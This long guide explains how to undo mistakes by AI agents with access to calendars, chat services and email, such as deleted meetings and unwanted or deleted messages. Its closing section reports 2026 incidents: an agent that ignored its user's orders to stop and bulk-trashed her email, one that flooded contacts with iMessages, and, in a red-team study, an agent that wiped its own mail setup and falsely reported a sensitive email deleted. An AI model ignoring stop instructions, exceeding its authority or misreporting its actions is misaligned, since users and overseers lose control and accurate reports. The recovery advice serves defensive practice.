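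In Microsoft Graph, an event's ID normally changes when the event moves to another folder or calendar, but its iCalUId identifies the meeting across calendars. The iCalUId is worth looking for in the agent's log because it helps to find the meeting in other people's calendars. The isOrganizer property is also worth looking for. It is true on the organiser's copy of the event, so it shows whether the agent could have cancelled the meeting for everyone.

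### Who hears about a change

| Action | Google Calendar API | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser creates or updates an event | Emails to guests depend on sendUpdates | Exchange emails the attendees |
| An attendee declines | The organiser's copy shows the response | Exchange tells the organiser unless the program turns this off |
| The organiser deletes the event | It leaves the guests' Google calendars, and emails depend on sendUpdates | Exchange sends the attendees a cancellation |
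| An attendee deletes their copy | Google treats this as declining | The copy goes, and Microsoft mentions no notice to the organiser |

Google's sendUpdates setting controls which guests are notified when an event is deleted. According to Google's *Events*, the reference for its delete call, "all" notifies every guest, "externalOnly" notifies only guests who don't use Google Calendar, and "none" notifies nobody. Google can update its own users' calendars without an email, but guests on other services need the email to learn of the change. An older setting, sendNotifications, is off by default, so an agent that sets neither probably deletes meetings without notifying anyone. Google warns that some emails may be sent even when the older setting is off.

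Graph has no setting for creating, updating or deleting an event without emailing the attendees. Nicolas760 (2021) requested one in *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, which Microsoft's forum lists as "New". An agent that invites the wrong people therefore emails them at once, and one event can have up to 500 attendees.

Graph offers two ordinary ways to remove a meeting. The DELETE call sends a cancellation if it runs on the organiser's calendar, according to Microsoft's *Delete event*. The cancel call does the same but lets the organiser add a comment, and fails if an attendee tries it. Cancel is better for withdrawing a mistaken invitation because the comment can explain what happened.

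The organiser can reverse a change of time or place by writing the old values back, which sends the attendees a second update. The description of an online meeting contains a block with the joining details, and Microsoft's *Update event* warns that removing this block disables the online meeting. An agent asked to shorten the description could remove it by accident.

### Reversing a decline

Graph's decline call notifies the organiser by default. Outlook then normally removes the meeting from the attendee's calendar and moves the request to Deleted Items, although Microsoft offers a setting that keeps declined events visible. In classic Outlook, the attendee can open the request in Deleted Items and accept it. If the request is gone, the organiser has to send a new one.

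A program shouldn't rebuild an attendee's copy with Graph's create call, because Graph would make the attendee the organiser and send invitations to everyone else on the list.

In Google Calendar, an attendee who removes a meeting also declines it. The meeting may not appear in the attendee's trash, because Google shows a deleted event there only to people who can edit the calendar on which it was created. The attendee can accept again from the invitation email or ask the organiser for another invitation. In either service, a short note to the organiser is sensible, because they may already have given the place to someone else.

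### Restoring an event in Google Calendar

A deleted event stays in the calendar's trash for 30 days. Google's *Delete an event* gives these steps, which work only on a computer:

1. Open Google Calendar, click the settings menu at the top right and choose "Trash".
2. Find the event and click "Restore" beside it, or select several events and restore them together.
3. If the event isn't there, check the trash of the user's other calendars, since each has its own.

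Anyone with permission to change events on the calendar can restore deleted events from the trash or delete them forever, so on a shared calendar a colleague may already have done either. In a company or school account, the administrator can check the audit log, which records the events people restore or remove from the trash (Google, 2015).

Google's help page doesn't distinguish between events deleted by a person and events deleted by a program, so an agent's deletions should appear in the trash too. Unlike Gmail's scopes, the calendar scopes don't separate editing from deleting. Google lists four scopes that permit the delete call, including the ordinary one for managing events.

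A program may also be able to restore a deleted event through the API. According to Qodex's *Delete an Event*, a copy of Nylas's documentation, Google keeps a deleted event readable for some time with the status "cancelled". Google has no separate restore call, but changing the status back to "confirmed" should return the event to the calendar. This would help an agent's developer who has to restore hundreds of events, although the method needs to be tested on an unimportant meeting first. For a few events, using the trash is simpler.

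### Restoring an event in Outlook

Outlook puts deleted events in the same folders as deleted mail. In Hawkins (2026), in *I have deleted a calendar invite by accident, I am the sender*, a Microsoft moderator who had tested the case told an organiser to use Outlook on the web:

1. Open Deleted Items and find the meeting.
2. Right-click it and select "Restore".
3. Check that it has returned to the calendar.

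If the meeting isn't in Deleted Items, the user can look for it in the recoverable items and move it to the calendar from there, as a Microsoft employee explains in *Restore deleted meetings* (lustig). The recovery deadlines are the same as for deleted mail.

The version of Outlook can affect whether deleted events appear. Florian5 (2025), in *Calendar Items Deleted impossible Restore*, found that new Outlook showed them in neither folder, and the user switched back to the classic version. An organiser who finds nothing can still try classic Outlook or the website, though this may not always work. Microsoft says the cancel call moves an event to Deleted Items, but Vinas (2023), in *As the meeting organizer, how do you restore a reoccurring canceled meeting*, reported that a cancelled series never reached that folder and that its past meetings had also gone from the calendar.

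An administrator can search for missing events with PowerShell. Ytria's *Recover deleted calendar events job*, the documentation for a commercial administration tool, describes a script that lists one user's recoverable events so the administrator can choose which to restore. For several users, the script needs date and subject filters and restores one matching event per user. If a repair goes wrong, the administrator should correct the restored event instead of deleting it and starting again, because deleting it from the organiser's calendar would send the attendees another cancellation.

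#### Events removed with permanentDelete

Graph's permanentDelete call moves an event to the hidden Purges folder, as it does with a message, according to Microsoft's *Remove-MgBetaUserEventPermanent*. The Calendars.ReadWrite permission covers both this call and ordinary deletion, just as a single permission covers both for mail. Microsoft doesn't say whether permanentDelete sends a cancellation, so the organiser should ask one attendee what their calendar shows before writing to all of them.

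Developers have had trouble finding these events again. In *How to restore a Deleted Event Using Graph API*, John (2026) describes moving a program from Exchange Web Services, Microsoft's older interface, to Graph. The old program hard-deleted a meeting, found it in Purges and moved it back to the calendar. With Graph, John tried both permanentDelete and the ordinary delete call, then searched Purges, Deleted Items and Deletions but found nothing.

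Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, answered that the folder should be the same as before. The problem was the search, because Graph's request for a mail folder's contents returns messages but not appointments. He suggested the listing call from Graph's import and export functions, which covers other kinds of items. John hadn't replied by then, so the thread doesn't show whether this worked, but Michev's explanation fits all three empty searches. An agent or script that reports "no deleted events found" may have used the wrong call.

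The old program's method may no longer be available, since Microsoft scheduled Exchange Web Services for retirement in October 2026. The quickest alternative is probably for an administrator to search Purges with PowerShell, which has to happen before the retention period ends.

### Deleting a series or a whole calendar

Deleting only part of a recurring meeting in Google Calendar can be harder to reverse than deleting more of it. Deleting one date puts that date in the trash. If someone deletes several dates together, they appear in the trash as a single row, and restoring that row brings them all back. But events deleted with "This and following events" bypass the trash, and Google says nobody can restore them. An agent working in the browser would choose this option if it tried to be careful by keeping the past meetings and removing only the future ones.

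A program using the API usually ends a series early by changing its recurrence rule, which sets how often the meeting repeats and until when. The organiser can restore the old rule if the agent logged it. Individual meetings that someone had moved or edited may still need fixing by hand.

Outlook stores the pattern of a recurring series in an event called the series master. In *Outlook Recurring Event Corruption* (LexLuc, 2026), a user updated a series and found that the master and all future events had disappeared and the past events had been duplicated. The moderator suggested looking for the series in Deleted Items first, then cleaning up the duplicates. An update to a series can therefore do as much damage as a deletion, and if an agent made the update, its log would contain no delete call.

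Clearing a calendar removes all its events at once. Google lets users clear their primary calendar, which they can't delete, and the API has a call for this. Google doesn't state in its instructions that cleared events go to the trash, so before giving an agent access, users should assume that clearing is permanent. If an agent does clear a calendar, the user should check the trash immediately. Deleting a secondary calendar, such as one for a project, carries a similar risk because each calendar has its own trash, which may disappear with it.

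Graph can also permanently delete a whole calendar in a work or school account, but not in a personal one. Microsoft's *Remove-MgUserCalendarPermanent* describes the events as removed from the mailbox and, unlike the page for single events, doesn't mention the Purges folder. An administrator should still search that folder.

These deletions can also generate many emails. In *Deleting Outlook events sends a lot of emails*, a developer on Nylas's forum reports that when they deleted a calendar containing a travel itinerary, Outlook sent the attendees a separate cancellation for each event.

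### A weekly meeting with 12 attendees

Suppose that at 10 a.m. an agent deletes a weekly meeting with 12 attendees, a room and a video link, and the organiser restores it at 11 a.m. The agent deletes the whole series with one ordinary delete call and, in Google Calendar, sets sendUpdates to "all".

| Part of the meeting | Google Calendar | Outlook with Exchange Online |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser's copy | Returns from the trash | Returns from Deleted Items |
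| Cancellation notices | Remain with all 12 attendees | Remain with all 12 attendees |
| Attendees' copies | Should return for guests on Google Calendar | Probably stay cancelled until the organiser sends an update |
| Earlier responses | Lost | May still appear in the organiser's copy, but are out of date |
| Room | Probably returns if still free | Probably needs booking again |
| Video link | Should return with the event | The old Teams link may still work |

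Restoring a deleted series in Google Calendar undoes most of the deletion, but guests have to respond again, so the organiser loses the record of who had agreed to come. If another team booked the room in the meantime, Calendar crosses out the room on the restored event. Google doesn't explain what happens to the video link, so the organiser should open it to check.

Results are less predictable for guests on other calendar services. In *Unable to delete Microsoft Outlook Events*, another thread on Nylas's forum, a Google organiser deleted a meeting, but the Outlook guest still saw it with "Canceled event:" in front of its name. Such a guest needs a new message to learn that the meeting is on again, so the organiser should send an update after restoring the event and ask outside guests to confirm they received it.

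In Exchange Online, cancelling a meeting removes it from the organiser's calendar but leaves it on the attendees' calendars, marked as cancelled. A Microsoft forum answer, *Cancelled the series meeting and the meeting disappear from mine* (2024), describes this as Outlook's normal behaviour. Restoring the organiser's copy from Deleted Items doesn't withdraw the 12 cancellation notices, so the organiser has to open the restored series and send an update, or create a new series if Outlook won't send one. The room mailbox also received a cancellation and has to accept the meeting again.

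A meeting's video link may still work after the meeting is deleted. In lustig's thread, a user named Nguyen Xuan Khoa described pasting the joining details of a deleted Teams meeting into a new event. Participants could then join under the old meeting ID and open its chat. This is one person's report, but the method is easy to try, and anyone who saved the old link could keep using it.

Cancelling the meeting by mistake and restoring it an hour later could generate up to 36 emails in the Outlook group: 12 cancellations, 12 updates and up to 12 new responses. If the agent had instead deleted the next ten dates one by one, it could have sent 120 cancellations before the repair. The organiser's update should say that the cancellation was a mistake and that the meeting continues at its usual time. Some attendees may have accepted other appointments during that hour, and only they can move those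 appointments.

### If the agent suppressed the notices

Now suppose the agent used Google's "none" setting, and eight of the attendees use Google Calendar while four use Outlook at other companies. Google's *Remove deleted users' events from a calendar* states that an event disappears from invitees' calendars when its organiser deletes it. The eight Google Calendar users therefore lose the meeting without explanation, while the four Outlook users receive no cancellation notice and still have the meeting on their calendars.

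The deletion is easier to undo if the organiser restores the series within the hour. The four outside guests' copies never changed, so they match the organiser's again and those guests don't need a correction. The eight colleagues should get the meeting back, though they have to respond again. If nobody notices the deletion, the four outside guests will join an empty call the following week. Setting sendUpdates to "externalOnly" would have notified them of the deletion.

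Suppressing cancellation notices is a bad default because attendees' copies of the event stay wrong until someone fixes the mistake, and the organiser no longer has an event from which to correct them. Software faults have caused the same problem for Outlook users. UWM's *Office 365 (How To) Outlook Calendar*, a help page from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, covers meetings that vanished from the organiser's calendar without a cancellation. It lists several possible repairs but says none of them worked every time.

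An administrator can still hold back calendar emails during a repair with a temporary mail rule in Exchange. *Managing Exchange Calendar invites during restore*, a guide from the backup company Keepit, explains how to do this, because restoring an event that attendees have lost sends them a new invitation. The rule makes sense only when the attendees' copies are intact. If they received the cancellation, they need the new invitation to find out that the meeting is back.

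## Deleting or unsending chat messages

Most chat services let a sender remove a message after delivery, which email rarely allows. The message disappears from the conversation for everyone, but its content may survive in notifications, on recipients' devices and in an organisation's records.

### What a deletion leaves behind

A phone often shows the first words of a message on its lock screen, so the recipient may read them before the sender deletes the message, even if deleting it also removes the notification. OpenClaw has a "silent" option that posts to Telegram or Discord without a notification. This may give the user more time to remove a mistake, although anyone with the conversation open sees the message immediately.

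Some devices also keep the message itself. Unsending an iMessage removes it from devices running iOS 16, macOS 13 or later, but not from those running older software. WhatsApp had a similar limitation in 2022, when iDownloadBlog's *WhatsApp now lets you delete a message after two days* noted that everyone in the chat needed the latest version. Recipients may also have taken a screenshot, forwarded the message or backed up their phone.

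Another participant's agent may also have a copy of a deleted message. According to OpenClaw's *WhatsApp*, the program saves up to 50 unprocessed group messages by default and gives them to the model the next time someone triggers the agent. These may include messages that have since been deleted from the group.

Employers and schools may keep deleted messages for legal or security reasons, so one deleted from a work chat may still turn up in an investigation.

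Before deleting an agent's message, the user should save its text, time and link, and note who could read it. If the message was wrong but not confidential, correcting it is often better than deleting it, because any replies will still make sense. An edit may not alert people who have already read the message, so the user should also send the correction as a new message.

### Eight services compared

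The API column in the table also covers interfaces that a service doesn't offer officially.

| Service | Who can delete | Time limit | Visible trace | API compared with the app | Can a deletion be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | The author, and others if the workspace allows it | None in general | Usually only if the message had replies | Same as the app with a user token, narrower with a bot token | No |
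| Microsoft Teams | The author, and team owners if the organisation allows it | None stated | A note that someone deleted the message | Requires a signed-in work or school user | Yes |
| Google Chat | The author, and managers of a shared space | None in general | Usually a note | An app acting as itself can delete only its own messages | No |
| WhatsApp | The author and group administrators | About two days | A note | Depends on the access path | No |
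| Telegram | The author, either person in a private chat, and group administrators | 48 hours for bots | None | Narrower for bots | No |
| iMessage | The sender | 2 minutes | A note on both sides | Not available to a basic script | No |
| Signal | The sender | About a day | A note | No official API for bots | No |
| Discord | The author and moderators | None in general | None | A bot needs moderator permission to delete other people's messages | No |

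The entries for Google Chat, Signal and Discord are less certain than the rest because they describe how these services have generally worked. Companies change their limits. According to Pocket-lint, WhatsApp first allowed 7 minutes for deletion, then an hour, and has allowed two days since August 2022. A user can check the current behaviour by having the agent send and delete a harmless message in a test conversation.

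### Slack: bot tokens and user tokens

According to Slack's *chat.delete method*, a program acting as a bot, with a bot token, can delete only messages posted by that bot, while one acting as a person, with a user token, can delete anything that person could delete in Slack. For most people that means their own messages, but for an administrator it may include many other people's. Kalkoken, answering a question on a programmers' forum, quoted older Slack documentation under which an administrator's token could delete "most messages posted in a workspace".

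A bot token protects colleagues' messages from a faulty agent but still lets the agent delete its own mistaken messages. OpenClaw posts as a bot by default. OpenClaw's *Slack setup* describes an optional user token, which the program uses only for reading unless someone changes the setting. If the user sets "postAs" to "user", OpenClaw does everything with the user's token. Colleagues then see the agent's messages as the user's own, and the agent can delete messages the user wrote years ago.

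To delete a message, the program needs the channel's ID and the message's timestamp. Agent products may ask for a link to the message instead. *How Do I Make My Agent Delete Slack Messages It Posted*, a help page from the agent maker Gumloop, tells users to enable the delete tool and then give the agent links to the messages in the same chat. If the tool is off, the user can ask a workspace administrator to remove the messages.

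Slack warns that a deletion may have partly succeeded even when the program receives certain errors, so someone should check the channel before the agent tries again. Slack's deletion call also can't delete a message that a program sent while impersonating another user.

Editing has similar limits. According to Slack, a program can edit only messages posted by the user or bot whose token it holds. It can't use the ordinary update call on ephemeral messages, which are temporary and shown to only one person.

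#### Cancelling a message before it appears

Slack lets a program schedule a message and cancel it later, which works like a longer undo-send window. According to Slack, the program can cancel the message until 60 seconds before it is due. If the agent's software schedules every message ten minutes ahead, the user has nine minutes to cancel it.

The software should save the ID that Slack returns for each scheduled message, because the cancellation call requires it. If the saved IDs are missing, another call lists the messages still waiting to be sent. As with delayed email, the developer should set the delay in ordinary code.

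### Teams: soft deletion and its reversal

Teams is the only service in the table with a documented call for reversing a deletion. A program can delete a Teams message with Microsoft Graph's softDelete call and restore it with undoSoftDelete. Both calls work in channels and private chats. The message's author can usually also restore it by clicking the "Undo" link that Teams shows in its place.

Each undo call restores one message or one reply. If an agent deleted a message and its 40 replies one by one, restoring them all takes 41 calls. The program needs the ID of each message, plus either the chat ID or the team and channel IDs, so the agent's log should include these. A successful call returns an empty response, so it helps to open the conversation afterwards and check the result.

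Microsoft doesn't state a deadline for the undo call. An organisation's retention policy may still remove the underlying message, so the user should restore it the same day.

A program can make either call only on behalf of a signed-in user with a work or school account. Microsoft offers no application permission, which would let a program act without a user. An administrator therefore can't use these calls in an unattended script to restore messages for the whole organisation. The safest option is to run the repair as the user whose account the agent used.

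The permissions alone may not be enough to delete a message. In a 2025 question on Microsoft's developer forum, LarsKnoll reported that Graph rejected requests to soft-delete channel messages. The messages' owner couldn't delete them in Teams either, so the likely cause was a restriction in the team or organisation. A user can test for this by trying to delete a message by hand before relying on an agent to remove its mistakes.

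### Telegram: 48 hours for bots

A Telegram user can delete a message from a private chat for both sides at any time, but a bot can do so only within 48 hours after the message was sent. PhpBotGram's *DeleteMessage* and an older aiogram page, both documentation for programming libraries, reproduce Telegram's rules and include the 48-hour limit.

Within that time, a bot can delete its own messages in private chats and groups. It can also delete messages it receives in a private chat, including the user's instructions. Those instructions may be evidence of what the user asked for, so the user should save the conversation before asking the agent to clean up.

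A bot that is an administrator of a group can delete anyone's messages there. The time limit on deletion therefore also limits the damage a faulty bot can do. In a group with 500 messages a day, it could delete about 1,000 messages, but not last month's discussion. If the bot posted something wrong three days ago, it can no longer delete the message, so a human administrator should remove it in the app.

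### WhatsApp: the app, a linked device or the business API

In WhatsApp, the sender presses and holds the message, taps the bin icon and chooses "Delete for Everyone". According to Which?, this works for up to two days, while editing works for only 15 minutes. Recipients see a note that someone deleted the message. Group administrators can also delete other members' messages.

OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp as a linked device, as WhatsApp Web does. Its listed message actions for WhatsApp include sending messages, polls and reactions, but not editing or deleting. The user therefore has to remove the agent's messages by hand from a phone on the same account. If the agent has its own number, as OpenClaw recommends, the user needs to be able to find and unlock the phone with that number within two days.

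Other linked-device software may offer more. Chat SDK's *Zaileys (WhatsApp)*, a guide to a connector for chat programs, covers editing and mentions deletion. These connectors are unofficial, and Chat SDK's *Baileys (WhatsApp)* warns that WhatsApp may suspend accounts that use them. A suspended user may be unable to delete messages before the two days are over.

Companies can also send messages through WhatsApp's official business API, which has traditionally had no way to delete a delivered message. A company should therefore assume its agent can only send a correction. The period in which people can delete messages in the app doesn't automatically apply to messages sent through the API.

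### iMessage: two minutes, and perhaps not for a script

A sender has two minutes to unsend an iMessage. On an iPhone, the user touches and holds the message and taps "Undo Send", according to Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone*. On a Mac, the user Control-clicks the message and chooses the same command. Unsending works only for iMessages, and Cult of Mac notes that senders can't unsend an SMS, which the same app uses for people without Apple devices.

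After two minutes, the sender can still edit the message until 15 minutes have passed, up to five times. An edit can correct a wrong time or address but doesn't hide confidential text, because recipients can normally open the earlier versions.

Agents usually send iMessages through a Mac program that may not be able to unsend them. OpenClaw uses a command-line program named imsg. According to OpenClaw's *Enabling the imsg private API*, imsg's basic mode can send and read messages but not edit or unsend them. Editing and unsending require the private API mode, which adds code to Apple's Messages app to reach functions that Apple doesn't offer to outside programs.

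To use this mode, the user has to turn off System Integrity Protection, which prevents modified system code from running on the Mac. Recent versions of macOS also require turning off a second check. OpenClaw calls this a real security tradeoff and suggests a separate Mac or user account for the agent. Setup involves restarting the computer in recovery mode, so nobody can complete it within two minutes of a mistake.

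Once the private API works, edit and unsend are on by default, but they apply only to messages that OpenClaw itself sent, according to OpenClaw's *iMessage private API actions*. They can also fail without warning, because the added code may stop running after Messages restarts or macOS updates while OpenClaw still lists the actions as available. The user may not have time to restart the code.

Turning off a Mac's protection just to be able to unsend messages within two minutes is not worth it on a personal computer. The user can unsend them just as well from an iPhone signed in to the same Apple account, although this is slow if the agent has sent many, as one reportedly did. Suppose an agent sends 60 iMessages at one a second, the user stops it after a minute, and unsending each message takes three seconds. The last message can be unsent for another 120 seconds, so the user can remove at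 most 40. The user can remove all 40 by starting with the oldest message and skipping any that have passed the two-minute limit, but only 30 by starting with the newest.

### What OpenClaw can edit or delete

OpenClaw's command reference lists edit and delete actions for some services, while its iMessage documentation describes additional ones. The combined list is as follows.

| Service | Edit | Delete or unsend | Main limitation |
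|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Yes | Yes | As a bot, only the agent's own posts |
| Microsoft Teams | Yes | Yes | No action for reversing a deletion |
| Discord | Yes | Yes | Other people's messages require moderator permission |
| Telegram | Yes | Yes | Deletion only within 48 hours |
| iMessage | In private API mode | In private API mode | Only messages that OpenClaw sent |
| WhatsApp, Signal and Google Chat | Not listed | Not listed | The user has to use the service's own app |

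An older OpenClaw installation may handle iMessage differently. OpenClaw's *BlueBubbles (macOS REST)* describes another way of connecting to it that could edit and unsend messages, although editing was broken on macOS 26.

Users can turn off some of these actions. OpenClaw has separate switches for editing and deleting on Telegram, and also has separate switches for iMessage. For Slack, OpenClaw's *Slack access control* lists a single switch for the whole group of message actions, and the switch is on by default. Turning it off to prevent deletions would probably stop the agent from posting as well.

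#### A message sent to every service

OpenClaw's broadcast command can send one message to people on every connected service. Suppose an agent uses it at 9 a.m. on Monday to send the wrong price to contacts on iMessage, Signal, Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. The user has these deadlines:

- **iMessage:** 9:02 a.m. on Monday, by hand or in private API mode.
- **Signal:** about 9 a.m. on Tuesday, by hand.
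- **Telegram:** 9 a.m. on Wednesday, if the bot does it.
- **WhatsApp:** about 9 a.m. on Wednesday, by hand.
- **Slack:** no fixed deadline, by hand or through the bot.

The user should start with iMessage. After 9:02, no deadline falls before the next day, so the user should turn next to the conversation with the most readers or the most sensitive ones. A customer may accept the wrong price at any time, so the user should send a correction before they finish deleting every copy.

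### When an agent deletes a conversation someone needed

Deleting a needed message is usually harder to undo than posting an unwanted one. Of the services in the table, only Teams offers a general way to restore a deleted message to the conversation. Slack's response to a deletion contains only the channel and timestamp, so a log that records only that response won't contain the message's text.

If the agent read the conversation before deleting it, the text may still be in the agent's log or in its saved chat with the user. OpenClaw can read earlier messages on Slack, Teams, Discord and Matrix, so an agent could save a conversation there before changing it. OpenClaw lists no action for reading earlier messages on Telegram or WhatsApp. Telegram's servers can't serve as a backup, because they keep incoming messages for a bot only until the bot collects them, and for no more than 24 hours.

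#### Copies an organisation may have

On work services, a copy may survive if an administrator chose a setting that keeps deleted messages before the message was deleted. The organisation's plan determines what administrators can keep and export.

| Service | What may keep a deleted message | How to get the text | Can the copy return to the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | A retention setting that keeps records of edits and deletions, or a legal hold | An export | Only as a new message |
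| Microsoft Teams | A retention policy or an eDiscovery hold | An eDiscovery search and export | Only as a new message, unless the undo call still works |
| Google Chat | A Vault retention rule or hold | A Vault search and export | Only as a new message |

Slack's usual setting keeps messages indefinitely, except those that somebody deletes, so an administrator who sees "keep all messages" may wrongly assume that the conversation is safe. To keep deleted messages, the setting has to include records of edits and deletions, and turning it on after the mistake won't recover earlier messages. An ordinary Slack export may also cover only public channels, and exporting private channels and direct messages can require a higher plan or Slack's approval.

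Teams stores the organisation's copies of messages in hidden parts of its Exchange mailboxes. Without a retention policy or hold, Microsoft may remove the copy of a deleted message within days, so the administrator should place a hold immediately. In Google Chat, the user should also check whether the conversation's history was on, because Chat removes messages after 24 hours when history is off.

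#### Putting the text back

A deleted message that someone pastes back into a channel has a new author and time, and it loses its reactions and place in the discussion. Pasting back hundreds of messages would also send members hundreds of notifications. It is better to post the exported conversation as one file, with the original names and times, and explain what happened. This compensates for the loss but doesn't restore the messages to the channel.

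The export may include private remarks or messages that people deleted on purpose. The administrator should remove these before sharing the file, and share it only with people who could read the original conversation.

#### Private chats

On private services, another participant may still have a copy of the conversation. On iMessage, deleting a message removes it only from the user's own devices, while unsending it also removes it from the recipient's. If the agent only deleted the message, the other person can send a copy. Recent Apple systems also have a "Recently Deleted" folder, which normally keeps deleted messages for about 30 days.

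A WhatsApp backup may contain the missing conversation. The user should turn off automatic backups as soon as they notice the loss, because a new backup may replace the one that still has the messages. Restoring an old backup may remove messages that arrived after it was made, so the user should export any newer chats first. Which? recommends backing up manually before moving to a new phone, and doing so is also sensible before connecting an agent.

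#### Deletions under another name

Some actions can remove messages without appearing as deletions in the log. On Discord, OpenClaw can ban someone from a server and specify how many days of that person's messages to delete. Lifting the ban lets the person return but doesn't restore the messages. If one member's recent messages have all disappeared, a ban may be the cause, so the log is worth checking for bans as well as delete calls.

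A whole Slack channel may also be missing because someone archived it. An administrator can reopen an archived channel with its history, but not a deleted one. OpenClaw's listed Slack actions don't include archiving or deleting channels, so the user should check the workspace's list of archived channels and any other tools that have access. An agent that has to tidy old channels should have a tool that can archive them but not delete them.

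## What affected users could restore

Providers document what users can restore after an agent's mistake, but it is harder to find out what people actually restored because most public reports end when the agent stops. The table covers six cases from 2026, one with a documented repair.

| Case | Access path | What the agent did | Restorable in principle | Reported recovery | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
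| Summer Yue's inbox | Command-line tool that calls the Gmail API | Trashed and archived hundreds of emails | All of them, if the description is right | None stated | Yue and the agent |
| Chris Boyd's iMessages | iMessage, through OpenClaw | Sent more than 500 messages | About 40 of the latest, at most | None stated | Boyd |
| Research agent, wiped mail program | Mail program on a virtual machine | Deleted its own mail set-up | Everything | The owner reinstalled the program, and the mail was still on the server | The researchers |
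| Research agent, disclosed mail | The agent's own mailbox | Gave an outsider details of 124 emails | Nothing | None stated | The researchers |
| Instinct assistant | Users' connected inboxes | Sent emails without consent | Nothing, once delivered to outsiders | None stated | Testers, through a news monitor |
| ChatGPT and the FBI | Linked Gmail account | Sent an email without permission | Nothing | None known | The user |

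### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue's OpenClaw agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, and many headlines said it had deleted her email. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* says in one paragraph that the agent deleted all her emails and in another that it trashed and archived hundreds. She could easily restore them only if the second description is correct.

Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces the agent's message, sent after Yue had killed its processes, that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". If the agent's account is accurate, Yue could still have restored all of them at that point. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates the event to 23 February, so Gmail would have kept the trashed emails until 25 March. It would not have deleted the archived ones, but its history of the changes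 might have lasted only until about 2 March.

#### How strong the evidence for trashing is

The agent used gogcli, a command-line tool for Google accounts whose commands begin with "gog". Willison describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it would "trash EVERYTHING" in the inbox that was older than 15 February and not on its keep list. That line begins with a hash sign, which marks it as a comment. It shows the agent's stated plan, and the command that followed could have done something else.

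The agent's later confession is not independent confirmation, because the same model wrote it. By then the agent had also lost part of its conversation. According to Yue, her large inbox triggered compaction, in which OpenClaw condenses earlier messages to make room for new ones, and this removed her instruction to wait for approval.

The tool could also delete mail permanently. gogcli (2026), the January documentation for version 0.6.1, shows that the tool requested full access to Gmail by default. It lists a "batch delete" command but none named "trash". An agent trying to trash mail could have added the TRASH label with a general labelling command, but it might instead have picked "batch delete" as the nearest match. gogcli's later documentation describes "batch delete" as permanent and requiring an additional grant of full access, and it recommends a separate trash command. Which version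 Yue used is not publicly known.

Before gogcli version 0.11.0, released in February, the "drive delete" command apparently removed some Google Drive files without putting them in the trash, although the January documentation describes the command as a move to the trash. The release notes list as a fix that the command now moves files to the trash by default, with permanent deletion as a separate option. This concerns files and not mail, but it is a good reason to check the trash itself instead of trusting a command's name.

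It still seems more likely that the agent moved Yue's missing mail to the trash, since the comment before the command and the message afterwards both describe trashing. If the agent used "batch delete" instead, Yue could no longer restore those messages herself.

#### What a repair would have involved

Opening the trash would have shown within a minute most of what could be restored. Based on the agent's comment, the user could have searched the trash for mail dated before 15 February. The screenshots show the agent setting more than one email address as the account to work on, so each account needed the same check.

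The log might have been less useful for restoring the archived mail. In version 0.6.1, the batch commands take a search query instead of a list of messages, so a log of those commands may contain only the query. Rerunning a query for old inbox mail would miss the messages the agent had already moved out of the inbox. The tool also has a command for reading Gmail's history, which a person could have used to identify the messages while that history was still available.

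By default, the tool also requested permission to change Gmail settings, and it had a command for creating filters. The coverage doesn't suggest that Yue's agent created any, but someone repairing an inbox after a similar run should check for new filters.

#### What Yue said afterwards

The reports give different but compatible figures for the number of messages. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, counts over 200 from Yue's primary inbox, and Mint's *Could your AI agent blackmail you* (2026) gives the same figure but calls them personal emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* refers to hundreds, as the agent did. None of the reports counts trashed messages, which have to be restored before a deadline, separately from archived ones.

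The reports also disagree on whether Yue lost anything. The AI Incident Database says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's news monitor, describes the event as data loss. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox and that Yue did not respond to its request for comment.

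Hindustan Times and Windows Central quote Yue's replies to questions on X. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She also said she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. She didn't mention restoring the mail in the quoted replies. Yue noticed the mistake within minutes and had once worked as an engineer at Google, so she was probably well placed to recover anything in the trash. However, public sources confirm neither the loss nor the recovery.

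### More than 500 iMessages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used OpenClaw to email himself a daily news digest. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (4 February 2026) reports that he then gave it access to iMessage. By his account, the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts.

Boyd could have reversed almost none of what the agent sent. If unsending each message took three seconds, he could have unsent about 40 within iMessage's two-minute limit, leaving more than 460. He probably had time for fewer, since he first had to notice the messages and stop the agent.

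The longer text of The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) doesn't specify which commands the agent used, how quickly it sent the messages, or whether Boyd tried to unsend any. According to the article, he later changed OpenClaw's code to reduce the risks, which may prevent a repeat but doesn't retrieve messages already sent.

The headline figure also emphasizes the less serious part of the mistake, the flood of messages that Boyd and his wife could delete from their own devices and easily explain to each other. The messages to other contacts needed correcting. The article doesn't give their number or content. Boyd had to know whom the agent had contacted before he could send a correction, so deleting the conversations from his devices first would have made the repair harder.

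### A wiped mail program and an intact mailbox

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe an agent reporting a deletion that had not happened. They gave several OpenClaw agents their own ProtonMail email accounts, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

One researcher emailed a fictional password to a colleague's agent, Ash, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it looked for alternatives and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this, then approved it again when Ash checked. Ash reset the account and reported that the reset was complete.

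Ash had deleted only the mail set-up on its own virtual machine. When Ash's owner opened the mailbox on ProtonMail's website, the email with the password was still there. He then reinstalled the mail software by hand.

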